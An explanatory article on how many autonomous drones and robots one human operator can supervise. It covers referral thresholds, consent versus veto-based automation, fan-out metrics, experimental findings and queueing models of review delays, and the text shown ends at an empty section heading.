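# Supervising many autonomous platforms: operator workload and referral delays

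## What happens when an autonomous system refers a case to a person?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and steps in when needed, instead of steering them continuously. The idea developed in the mid-1970s and now covers drones, ground robots, driverless vehicles and networks of fixed sensors. Any machine supervised this way is called a platform. A summary from HFES, the American professional society for human factors research, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

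No automation can handle every case, so designers usually let it make referrals, which are cases it passes to a person because they are uncertain or suspicious. A delivery robot may refer a blocked kerb, and an armed drone may refer a vehicle that might be a target. One attentive person can easily handle the referrals from one machine. If that person supervises fifty, the workload depends heavily on how often cases come and how long each one takes. While the operator answers a referral, the other five functions get less attention.

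### From score to answer

A drone might watch a road for vehicles with mounted weapons. Its classifier, a program that sorts the objects in a camera image into categories, gives each vehicle a score from 0 to 1. The drone ignores anything below 0.2, reports anything above 0.9 as a detection, and refers anything in the uncertain band between them to a person. A pickup truck with something long in its bed scores 0.6, so the drone refers it. The edges of the band are referral thresholds, the levels of uncertainty or suspicion at which the automation refers a case instead of deciding it.

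A mistake at this stage may never be discovered, because the system refers only images with uncertain scores. Under a tarpaulin, the same truck might have scored 0.05, and the drone would have flown on without making a referral. Adding reviewers would not catch that error unless someone also sampled the discarded images.

Widening the band brings in more such errors, and with them more false referrals, cases that turn out to have needed no human attention. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) looked at plans to turn air traffic controllers into managers of exceptional situations, and argued that software which flags exceptions typically does so too early or too late. They attribute this partly to designers confusing anomalies with exceptions. An anomaly is a deviation in the process itself, while an exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge is not handling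 the situation well, or soon won't be. The truck's score of 0.6 describes one image and doesn't indicate whether the drone could settle the matter alone by circling for a second look.

Next, the drone sends the case to a reviewer. The prototype in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which searches for incidents such as house fires, returns each incident's location and the supporting camera frames, which is roughly the minimum a reviewer could use. To judge the truck, a reviewer may also need the preceding half minute of video or the position of friendly troops. The data link can lose or delay the message, or compress the image so much that a gun barrel and a length of pipe look the same.

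The case waits until the operator is free. *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (Mobility Engineering Technology, 2014), by the US Navy researchers Joseph DiVita, Robert Morris and Maria Olinda Rodas, treats this as a queue in which tasks are the customers, and operators, software and vehicles are the servers. In its simulated scenario, one operator defends an oil platform at sea. The operator picks an unknown contact and assigns a surface vessel to it. When the vessel arrives, the operator opens a picture and judges whether the contact is friend or foe. If it is a foe, the operator assigns an underwater vehicle to attack it, then gives the command to engage when that vehicle arrives. A single hostile contact therefore joins the same person's queue four times, and each time it may wait behind other contacts or behind a vehicle heading into a hazard.

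How full the operator's day is can be put in one number. Utilization is the share of the operator's time spent on tasks, and in a queue it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean handling time:

utilization = (referrals per hour) × (hours per referral)

An operator who receives 20 referrals an hour and spends two minutes on each is busy for 40 minutes of that hour, a utilization of 0.67. At 30 referrals an hour, utilization reaches 1 and the operator has no time for anything else, but long waits begin well before that point.

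When the operator opens the image of the truck, the decision depends on situation awareness, which is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Someone who has just spent two minutes on another drone starts with very little of it. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, described a closely related difficulty in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). In this "out-of-the-loop problem", people absorbed in one task must suddenly find and correct a fault in another. The more absorbed they are in the first task, the worse they respond to the second. People asked to approve a machine's proposal can also miss that it conflicts with their goals. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports this problem among pilots, especially those short of time.

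Finally the answer travels back. For it to count, the whole chain has to fit inside the deadline:

sending + waiting + judging + returning ≤ deadline

A faster reviewer shortens the review time, and also the wait in the queue if the cases ahead move faster. Even a correct answer that meets the deadline can be out of date. For example, an operator may judge a truck while it is on an empty road, but by the time the drone receives the answer, the truck may have parked beside a clinic. If the deadline passes without an answer, the drone carries out the default action its designers chose.

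### What silence means

Management by consent and management by exception look almost identical on the operator's screen but behave very differently when the operator is late. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of airline pilots, makes the same distinction between automation that needs the pilot's explicit consent and automation that can start actions on its own. The two are levels five and six on the ten-step list of supervisory control that Dekker and Woods reproduce from the engineer Thomas Sheridan.

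If the operator doesn't answer a referral, a system that works by consent does nothing, while one that works by exception goes ahead. An overloaded operator therefore leaves machines idle and targets or casualties unattended in the first case, and lets through unexamined actions in the second. Neither default is always safe. When a drone detects a possible weapon, doing nothing is careful if the alternative is to fire, but negligent if the alternative is to warn a convoy.

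The phrase "management by exception" is much older than autonomous systems, and it used to have a looser meaning. Frederick Taylor recommended in 1911 that managers receive only condensed reports, which an assistant would first go through to point out the especially good and especially bad exceptions. Sheridan and others applied the idea to automation, with the computer in the assistant's role. Dekker and Woods object that this model assumes a supervisor who waits for trouble, whereas effective supervisors look for it.

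A 1976 report on newly automated steel plants at Hoogovens, the Dutch steelmaker, described supervisors who could see little of what the control system was doing. They had time to act, but they were unsure whether intervening would interfere with the automatic correction, so they frequently left faults to grow. A missing veto therefore does not show whether an operator looked and agreed, looked and hesitated, or never looked at all. Operators also have a reason to hesitate, because waiting brings more evidence that something is wrong, though it leaves less time to fix it.

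### Steering, monitoring and judging

Discussions of "one operator, many drones" often conflate three jobs. Steering means controlling a platform's movement, either with a stick or through continual corrections. Monitoring means watching the platforms and noticing when one needs help. Judging means deciding the cases that platforms flag, such as whether a truck carries a gun. Steering requires nearly continuous attention, monitoring seems to require little until something goes wrong, and judging comes in separate cases that can pile up.

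When a drone gets into difficulty, it has no pilot on board, so its operator has to switch from watching dots on a screen to directly controlling one aircraft in a degraded and perhaps unknown state. The operator then stops watching everything else. An air traffic controller doesn't have to make this switch, because the controller only monitors and directs while an airliner's pilot stays in charge and deals with the problem. The Defense Science Board therefore warned against reasoning that because one controller safely handles many aircraft, one operator should be able to handle many drones once they fly themselves. It called this the air traffic control metaphor fallacy, after a 2010 chapter by Murphy and Burke.

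In practice one person often does all three jobs. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a trial of a robot team at a simulated lander site. The operator guided the exploration by placing points of interest on a map, checked and adjusted the scientific targets that a scout robot suggested, and took direct control of a robot if its autonomy failed. Direct control demands the most effort from the operator. *HECTOR* (2026) notes that many robot fleet systems give the operator only static displays or plans to review after the event, and that when conditions change the operator has to fall back on remote steering, which scales poorly as the fleet grows.

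Regulators have mostly worried about the first two jobs. Under the US civil rules that *GURU* (2026) summarises, one person needs a waiver to operate the controls of more than one small drone at a time, or to serve as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one, but these limits do not cover judging pictures.

### How many people a drone takes now

Large military drones already divide the jobs among different people. In *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Richard Drake writes that older types can require up to 150–200 people each. Kelsey (2014), in the US Air Force release *PRA community launches 65th CAP, meets SecDef initiative*, gives a similar figure of up to 180, but for a whole combat air patrol. A patrol keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock, which generally takes three drones in the region and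 a fourth at home for training, according to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*. Drake's range therefore fits the staffing for each aircraft on station, while 180 people over four drones comes to about 45 per aircraft owned. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looking for 65 in 2013*, the Air Force's chief of staff told Congress the Air Force's count was around 170, after an earlier estimate of about 140.

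Few of these people fly the aircraft. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Pentagon, gives ten pilots and ten sensor operators (who work the cameras and other instruments) for each continuous patrol by Predator or Reaper aircraft. These numbers allow for round-the-clock shifts, leave, training and administration. The basic crew at the controls is one pilot and one enlisted crew member, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet for the Reaper. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists the same numbers of pilots and sensor operators, and a crew of 30 for full-motion video alone. Time, citing a chart from the Defense Science Board, reported that pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 percent of the staff. A Predator patrol needed 76 maintainers, and 52 people to sift what the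 sensors collected.

Those 52 do something close to the judging job, and their share of the staff grows with the sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* quotes an Air Force spokesman's figure of about 260 people per patrol for the high-altitude Global Hawk, about 160 of them imagery analysts. The Board's chart shows 96 people doing that work, but by either count the analysts far outnumber the flight crew. The Board estimated that about a third of the staff behind Air Force drones processed sensor data, and that even so they found it very hard to keep up. Software that let one pilot fly four Predators would shrink one of the smaller groups on the list, but the analysts would have as much video to process as before.

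The number of people each platform needs matters because trained people are scarce. The Board reported that by 2012 the Air Force had declared staffing its unmanned aircraft to be its most critical personnel problem. In 2020 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the unit training drone crews had been short of instructors since 2016 and that officials had temporarily shortened training to cope. Small combat drones don't need huge support crews, but they still usually need at least one operator each. Drake describes one operator per drone as the usual practice in Ukraine, and as better than the norm elsewhere, where several people commonly run a single system. He says training an operator for traditional remotely piloted weapons takes three to four weeks, which becomes a problem when an army needs thousands of operators.

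Militaries would like each operator to supervise several aircraft. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave at least one operator per aircraft as the military baseline. In its CODE programme, a single mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications down and GPS unavailable. In Drake's version, the operator sets objectives ("investigate this track") while software handles navigation and coordination. The operator still authorises each engagement, however, and every added aircraft can bring more engagements to authorise. This raises the questions of how many platforms one person can oversee before some go too long without attention, which researchers estimate as "fan-out", and what happens to the cases that nobody reaches in time.

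## How many vehicles can one operator supervise?

Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed fan-out for ground robots in the early 2000s. Its simplest form requires measuring only how long a platform can run alone and how long the operator takes to help it.

### Deriving fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a robot whose operator has just looked away. At first the robot does well. Later it reaches the end of its instructions, or drifts into a tree, and its performance falls. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave it alone before performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Together they make up one full cycle, so each robot takes this share of the operator's attention:

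attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is the same fraction turned upside down:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

While one robot runs alone, the operator has time for neglect time / interaction time other robots. The "plus one" is the robot itself.

Suppose a platform runs alone for 2,970 seconds, just under 50 minutes, and then refers a case that takes 30 seconds to review. Each cycle lasts 3,000 seconds and the operator works for 30 of them, so one platform takes 1% of the operator's time and fan-out is 2,970/30 + 1 = 100. For someone driving a car, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is about 1.

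At exactly 100 platforms, utilization is 1, and the arrangement works only if each platform needs attention just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) explain that the formula assumes requests come one at a time and the operator responds to each immediately. It also assumes the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help and always attends to the right vehicle. They also note that the formula doesn't connect the number of vehicles to how well the mission goes.

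In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. If the robot keeps working while the operator deals with it, this gives the same answer as the formula above. If it stops throughout its review, fan-out is 99 instead of 100, because one of the 100 platforms the operator serves is always standing still. The difference matters more when platforms need frequent help. With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, fan-out is three if the robot keeps working during the interaction and two if it stops.

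Both inputs are harder to measure than they look. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by placing a simulated robot at a random spot with a random goal and timing it until it stopped making progress. The results were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early. Users also often didn't trust the robot to handle small problems, so they gave it shorter tasks than it could have managed. If a figure like 2,970 seconds came from a test without an operator, it would probably be lower with one. Designers can also lengthen neglect time without improving anything, since, as Olsen and Goodrich note, a slower robot takes longer to run into trouble.

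Interaction time doesn't stay constant either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect it to grow with team size, because more robots take longer to look over and are in a wider range of situations. If choosing the next case and getting oriented add ten seconds to each 30-second review, fan-out falls from 100 to about 75.

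### Adding the time a vehicle waits

A vehicle that needs help may not get it immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add wait time to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

With the same platforms and a mean wait of 70 seconds, this gives 2,970/100 + 1, or about 31 platforms. The wait reduces the estimated capacity by more than two-thirds, even though the cycle lasts about 50 minutes.

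Cummings and Mitchell distinguish two reasons for the wait. One is a queue, in which the operator knows that a vehicle needs help but is busy with another. The other is lost situation awareness, in which the operator doesn't realise that anything is wrong. Some problems have obvious signs, such as an engine failure, while others develop slowly, such as a navigation system that drifts off course, but an operator can overlook either kind for minutes. Both reasons count equally in the formula because the vehicle performs badly for as long as it waits, whatever the cause.

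Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit that allows for human inefficiency, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. But an operator with 31 of these platforms would spend only about 30% of the time on reviews, so the limit doesn't come from a shortage of working time. The formula counts each second of waiting as a second of the operator's work, although several platforms can wait at the same time. The wait also depends on the number of platforms, which the formula is supposed to find, so someone has to measure the wait on a real team or calculate it from a model of the queue.

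### The 2008 experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation where one person supervised four armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when threats or targets changed, oversaw the arming and firing of weapons, and answered occasional questions from a simulated superior.

Twelve people took part, including students, officer trainees and active-duty military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

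Each participant used one of four levels of automation, with three people at each level. The lowest level showed the schedule as a table of text, and the next showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also marked periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested changes. At the highest level, known as management by exception, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

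The software recorded three kinds of delay:

| Delay | What the software counted | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Queue | A drone waited while the operator finished with another, then moved straight to it | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Lost situation awareness | A drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

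The longest delays came when the operator was free to help but didn't. Some participants forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling. Others let a drone fly into a danger area without trying to redirect it. These delays made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

However, the software inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so it couldn't distinguish participants who hadn't noticed a problem from those who had and were working out what to do before clicking on the drone. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that mouse and cursor records couldn't show when people were reorienting themselves to a new problem. The 263.7 seconds may therefore include some time participants spent thinking after they had noticed the problem.

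Adding the waits from the harder session to the formula lowered estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The reduction was 36% even when the software fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. That software removed much of the routine work, but the operator still had to notice when a drone was heading for the wrong target or needed a new route.

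### Why the advice made things worse

Participants who received scheduling advice did surprisingly badly. In the harder session, their drones waited in queues as long as the plain-table group's and significantly longer than the veto-system group's. The advised participants also took longer than the veto group to notice problems.

Cummings and Mitchell trace this to the button for requesting a later deadline at a target. The software showed future clashes and often recommended moving a deadline. Each recommendation solved one clash but sometimes created another, and the simulated commander could refuse the request. Whenever these participants had nothing else to do, they fixated on clearing the predicted clashes, an extra task that was never finished, and missed drones that needed help immediately. Long queues then formed late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan came due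 together.

Three people are too few to settle how much capacity is lost with any of these displays. Each percentage for the harder session is based on a total of an hour and a half of work, and the standard deviation for lost-awareness time is nearly as large as the mean. Differences in lost-awareness time between the four displays weren't statistically significant overall (p = 0.144), and the comparison between advice and veto in the harder session only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Any wait increases the denominator of the capacity formula, so capacity was bound to fall, and the experiment could only show by how much.

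Other results are more reliable. Every participant did both the easier and the harder session, and waits from queuing and from lost awareness both increased when there was more replanning (p = 0.001 for each). Unnoticed problems were the largest source of delay in both sessions. But there were always four drones, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the specific figures to other tasks.

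### The 70% limit

An often-quoted rule is that an operator shouldn't be busy more than 70% of the time, counting time spent perceiving and deciding as well as acting. Cummings and Mitchell report that operators in several studies performed significantly worse above that level. They cite three works, including Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 study of operators who supervised missiles and gave them new targets. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) cite the missile study for a different figure, supervisory control of up to 12 vehicles.

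The share of time an operator is busy is easier to apply to other tasks than a count of missiles. If each platform takes 1% of the operator's attention, a 70% limit allows 70 platforms. The wait-time formula, using a 70-second wait, gave 31 for the same platforms. The results differ by more than a factor of two because the first method counts the operator's work and the second penalises the time vehicles spend waiting.

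Utilization also doesn't capture the biggest delay in the 2008 experiment. An operator who sits idle while a drone flies into danger has low utilization and would easily pass the 70% test. Cummings and Mitchell call utilization a gross measure because it lumps every kind of interaction together. Two operators can each be busy 70% of the time, one with 30-second reviews and the other with ten-minute reviews, but a newly referred case will usually wait much longer for the second operator. The 70% rule is a reasonable warning of overload in tasks like those that produced it, but an operator who stays below 70% may still miss things or answer late.

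### What two averages leave out

Suppose 31 platforms each refer a case every 3,000 seconds. If the cases are evenly spread, one arrives about every 97 seconds, and the operator finishes each review long before the next case arrives. But if a sandstorm makes all 31 refer a case at once, the last one waits 15 minutes before the operator opens it. Average neglect and interaction times over a whole day might be the same in both situations.

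For similar reasons, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that the two averages are useful but "not rich enough" to describe or predict much of what vehicles do. They instead use probability distributions estimated from records of a working team. The distributions describe how a vehicle's condition changes while the operator attends to it and while the operator neglects it, how long the operator takes to pick the next vehicle, and which one the operator picks. All of them can vary with the condition of the vehicles and the time elapsed in the mission. The researchers then simulate whole missions by drawing repeatedly from these distributions.

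In a test of the approach, 64 people each led teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles through an unmapped building. They had eight minutes to bring out as many objects as possible before the building exploded with everything still inside. Before a vehicle could pick up an object, the operator had to find an American city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image. Participants scored one point for each object brought out and lost one for each vehicle left behind.

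Teams collected more objects as they grew from two vehicles to six, but eight did no better than six. They also lost more vehicles as they grew from two to four and from four to six. How many vehicles one person should supervise therefore depends on what a lost vehicle is worth compared with the objects collected. Six is clearly better than two if the vehicles are cheap and the objects are injured people, but a smaller team may be better if each vehicle costs more than the objects it brings out are worth. Nehme and Cummings similarly describe planners looking for the team size with the lowest total cost, since too few aircraft miss targets and too many cost more to operate.

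Automation helped only partly. One aid suggested two possible cities on the map and was right about 70% to 75% of the time. Another let idle vehicles choose their own destinations unless the operator overruled them within 15 seconds. Operators collected significantly more objects with both aids than with none, but not with either aid alone. No combination significantly changed the number of vehicles lost.

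The model matched the number of objects almost exactly for teams without either aid. It slightly overestimated the number of vehicles lost in teams of six and eight, which Crandall and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of modelling which vehicles the operator helps in the last moments before the explosion. The model's realism required 22 vehicle states and detailed logs of people doing the task. Fan-out is much cruder, but a designer can estimate it before the system exists.

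### Delivery pilots with 76 drones

Some newer operations assign far more vehicles to each operator than any of these experiments did. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested pilots from the drone-delivery company Wing on its simulator. Seven took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The remaining six each did two one-hour trials over the Dallas–Fort Worth area. In one trial, an average of about 27 or 31 drones were in the air at once, depending on the number of launch sites. The other trial averaged 76, with a peak of 96. Both included encounters with crewed aircraft and a change to bad weather.

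The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 60 or more meant overload. Workload averaged 28.5 and 29.4 in the trials with fewer drones and 29.2 in the trial with about 45 more, so the extra drones made no practical difference. The pilots rated their own workload even lower.

Before comparing these results with a prediction, the researchers had built a workload model around the formula

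w = a(1 + r ln n)

where *n* is the number of drones, *a* is the workload of monitoring one, and *r* sets how quickly workload grows. The logarithm reflects the idea that people scan a crowded display efficiently, so each extra drone adds less work than the one before. Using experience from earlier projects, they set *r* at 0.5. The model still predicted overload throughout, with averages of 77.8 for the smaller fleets and 91.8 for the larger one. It expected workload to rise by about 18% with the extra drones, but its prediction was already more than two and a half times too high for the smaller fleets. The researchers blame limitations of the modelling tool and the lack of good workload models for this kind of job.

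The job itself explains much of the gap. Wing's software assigns and flies the deliveries, so the pilots mostly watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather. They spent 71% of their time looking at the four displays on the map of crewed traffic, which is the same whether 30 or 76 drones are flying. In practice, they could either pause new departures for the whole fleet at once or order drones to land immediately, and the experiment left out the landing order. Pilots did not have to interpret a separate image from each drone.

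Adams and colleagues tested six pilots, all employed by Wing, who always did the trial with the most drones second. The pilots had learned the procedures by then, and practice may have hidden some added difficulty. The study therefore doesn't justify the conclusion that its results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. The results do show that the number of aircraft is a poor guide to workload when the operator doesn't deal with them one by one.

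Pilots could also miss things when their workload was low. In the trials with fewer drones, four of the six still hadn't responded correctly to the change in the weather report when a question came about two minutes later. Three were still wrong when another question came nearly six minutes after the change. This was partly because of the display, which showed the weather as a block of text that an experimenter replaced by hand, and most of these errors disappeared in the later trial. But these trained pilots, whose workload was well within the normal range, still had the same kind of delay that dominated Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

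### Police pilots with four drones

US police have begun to use much lower ratios, under waivers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an article the drone maker Skydio sponsored on a police news site, the Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four Skydio drones. The New York Power Authority got a similar approval in January 2026. Skydio says the FAA then created a streamlined process for public safety organisations, and that 12 more agencies received approval, including the police departments of New York City and San Francisco.

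This account comes from the manufacturer and contains no workload measurements, but it does describe what the pilots do. A pilot may send a second drone to replace one whose battery is running low, or send a drone to a new emergency call while the previous one flies home by itself. The pilot can also start up to four inspections or security patrols at once. The drones usually stay below 200 feet or close to a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. The pilot sees live video from every drone, can command them all to pause, descend or return with one click, and can take manual control of any of them.

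The regulator has permitted four drones per pilot under those conditions, but that doesn't establish how many video feeds a police officer can watch properly. When one drone relieves another, the pilot has two aircraft but only one scene to judge. Four patrols at four sites could need far more attention, particularly if people appeared on all four feeds at once.

### Why the number changes with the task

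Porat and colleagues found the same divide within a group of five reservists, who had four to seven years' experience with military drones and did different jobs on a simulator. When they had to check the aircraft's health, such as engine and communication readings, against a paper checklist, they found five drones exhausting. Each drone took about five minutes to check, and the operators said they couldn't imagine handling a sixth.

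The researchers then showed all the readings together on the screen and marked abnormal values. Checking a drone now took two minutes, operators spotted most faults within about five seconds, and the figures stayed much the same with ten drones. After further changes to the display, Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones. The limit was three if the operator also controlled the missions and cameras. The drones hadn't become any more capable, but practice may account for some of the improvement, since the same five people returned for each version of the health-checking task.

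Whether a ratio from one job applies to another therefore depends on what the operator does for each platform. Giving one order to a whole fleet or swarm takes about as long for 100 drones as for ten, but judging whether each of 100 trucks carries a weapon takes 100 separate decisions, even if the drones fly perfectly. The time the operator spends on each platform matters just as much. If the platform that runs alone for 2,970 seconds needs five minutes of remote steering at the end instead of a 30-second review, fan-out drops from 100 to about 11, even before counting any time platforms spend waiting for the operator.

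## How fast do delays grow as referrals increase?

In the running example, each platform runs alone for 2,970 seconds and then refers a case that takes 30 seconds to review. That comes to 1.2 referrals per platform-hour and a fan-out of 100. The wait-time formula needs the delay as an input, but fan-out doesn't give the delay for a fleet of 50 or 90 platforms. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can supply it.

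### One operator and one queue

Delays arise because cases bunch together and some reviews overrun. If cases came at even intervals and every review took exactly 30 seconds, no case would wait, even with 90 platforms. To account for this variation, the standard model assumes that cases arrive at random, with a case equally likely in any second regardless of when earlier ones arrived, and that review times vary around their mean.

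A newly referred case has to wait for the cases ahead of it. Let L be the mean number of cases in the system, counting those in the queue and the one under review. Let S be the mean review time, and W the mean total delay from referral to the end of the review. On average the new case finds L others ahead of it, each needing S more seconds, and then needs its own review:

W = L × S + S

A general rule about queues, Little's law, gives a second equation. The mean number of cases present equals the arrival rate, λ, multiplied by the mean time each case stays:

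L = λ × W

If 90 cases arrive per hour and each stays for two minutes, for example, three are present on average. Putting the second equation into the first gives W = λSW + S. Since λS is the utilization, ρ, this becomes

W = S / (1 − ρ)

*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025), a NASA study, applies this model to one remote pilot who makes the radio calls for a fleet of air taxis. In the running example, each platform adds 1 percentage point to utilization, so with 50 platforms the average time per case, W, is 30 / (1 − 0.5) = 60 seconds. The share of cases that take longer than t seconds is e^(−t/W).

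| Platforms | Utilization | Mean cases waiting or under review | Mean total delay | Share taking over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 | 60 s | 37% |
| 70 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 100 s | 55% |
| 90 | 0.90 | 9 | 300 s | 82% |
| 95 | 0.95 | 19 | 600 s | 90% |

Halving the operator's free time doubles the delay. Going from 50 platforms to 70 adds 40 seconds, while going from 90 to 95 adds 300. A planner who tests a system with 70 platforms and sees delays of under two minutes could greatly underestimate the delay at 95.

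With 50 platforms and a 60-second deadline, more than a third of cases are late, even though the operator is idle half the time. At the often-quoted limit of 70% utilization, more than half are late. With a ten-minute deadline, about one case in 400 would be late at the same utilization, so a utilization limit is of little use unless the deadline is also stated.

The earlier estimate of 31 platforms assumed too long a wait before review. It used a mean of 70 seconds, but in the queue model the mean wait is about 13 seconds with 31 platforms and reaches 70 seconds at 70 platforms. The wait-time formula and the queue model give the same result at about 50 platforms, where a case waits 30 seconds and then takes 30 seconds to review.

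### What the model assumes

Saephan and Sadler list the assumptions: arrivals and completions are random, the gaps between arrivals and the review times both follow an exponential distribution, one operator does all the reviews, and the queue can grow without limit. In an exponential distribution, short times are common and very long ones are rare. The time already spent on a review doesn't help predict how much remains, which is why the derivation could count a review already under way as needing another S seconds.

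They call these assumptions "quite restrictive" but defend them for air taxis. Each taxi calls air traffic control at fixed points on its route, so its calls are predictable, but calls from many taxis at different stages of their journeys look random when they reach the same pilot. Treating the calls as random is reasonable as long as the taxis' positions are unrelated, and would fail if they all took off together.

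Their data on call lengths fit the model less well. They timed 1,075 radio exchanges from an earlier simulation in which 12 licensed pilots each managed four or 12 aircraft. When pilots managed four aircraft, exchanges averaged 14.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds. In an exponential distribution the standard deviation equals the mean, so the calls varied much less in length than the model assumes.

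The formula also assumes that platforms keep sending cases at the same rate however long the queue gets, that cases are independent of one another, and that the operator's average speed stays the same. Each assumption can fail, and some failures make the real delay much shorter than the table shows, while others make it much longer.

### Platforms that stop while they wait

While a delivery robot waits at a blocked kerb for an operator's answer, it sends no new cases, which limits the queue. The simple formula gives no finite delay for 100 or more platforms, but the delay for a fleet of fixed size is still finite.

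The operator can finish at most one case every 30 seconds. With N platforms taking turns, the average time between one platform's reviews is therefore at least 30N seconds. The platform runs for 2,970 of those seconds and spends the rest waiting or under review:

mean total delay ≥ 30N − 2,970 seconds

For 120 platforms this gives 3,600 − 2,970, or at least 630 seconds. Each added platform raises this minimum by 30 seconds. The actual mean delay rises more slowly just past the fan-out point, where it is still well above the minimum, and comes close to the minimum only in larger fleets. If running times and review times follow exponential distributions, as in the simple model, the full calculation gives these means:

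| Platforms | Platforms keep sending cases | Platforms stop until answered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 s | 57 s |
| 70 | 100 s | 88 s |
| 90 | 300 s | 167 s |
| 95 | 600 s | 205 s |
| 100 | grows without limit | 256 s |
| 120 | grows without limit | 647 s |

The two models barely differ at 50 platforms, but at 95 the simple formula overstates the delay almost threefold. The fixed fleet has a shorter queue, but its platforms lose working time. At 120 platforms, each one spends about 18% of its time waiting or under review, and growing the fleet from 100 to 120 raises the operator's output only from about 112 to 119 reviews an hour.

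The right-hand column applies when a platform waits for an answer after referring a case, such as a drone that circles a suspicious truck until someone responds. If the drone instead flags the truck and flies on, it can flag another vehicle a minute later, so the left-hand column is a closer fit.

### When some reviews take much longer

Two operators can both average 30 seconds per review and have very different queues. If arrivals are random, the mean wait before review begins is

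wait = S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2

where c is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean. The simple model has c = 1, and the last factor disappears. At 90 platforms that gives a wait of 270 seconds. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, c would be zero and the wait would halve to 135 seconds. With the variation that Saephan and Sadler measured in radio calls, about 0.4, it would be 157 seconds.

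Image review times probably vary more than the length of a scripted radio call. Suppose nine cases in ten are obvious and take ten seconds, while the tenth takes three and a half minutes because the operator has to replay video and check where friendly troops are. The mean is still 30 seconds, but c is now 2, and the wait at 90 platforms rises to 675 seconds. The long reviews are 10% of cases but take up 70% of the operator's working time, so a new case that finds the operator busy has usually arrived during a long review. A trial that recorded only the mean review time would not reveal this effect.

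Cases can also come back for another review, as some tasks do in the US Navy model that Mobility Engineering Technology describes. If the operator sends a case back after one review in five, the number of reviews rises by 25%. A fleet of 72 platforms then keeps the operator as busy as 90 would without repeat reviews, and the mean delay per review rises from 107 seconds to 300.

### Twenty platforms and one fire

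The formula assumes that referrals arrive at random, so it doesn't account for bursts, such as the sandstorm that made 31 platforms refer a case at once. Twenty platforms normally produce a utilization of 0.2, for which the formula predicts a mean total delay of 37.5 seconds. But if all 20 are watching the same valley and flag the same smoke at once, the last case waits through 19 reviews, or 570 seconds, before its own review begins.

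In a larger fleet, the backlog lasts much longer than the burst. Twenty extra cases add 600 seconds of work, which the operator can do only when free from the routine cases that keep arriving. With 70 platforms, 30% of the operator's time is free, so the backlog takes an average of 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) to clear. With 90 platforms, it takes 100 minutes. If smoke, dust or fog returns every hour or so, the operator of 90 platforms never catches up.

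Bursts can also happen without an outside event. Drones that take off together and fly similar distances run low on battery at about the same time. A planner can stagger their launches. Software that recognised the 20 smoke images as one fire could send the operator a single case. But when the events are separate, as with 20 vehicles in a convoy, someone still has to judge each one.

### When a busy operator slows down

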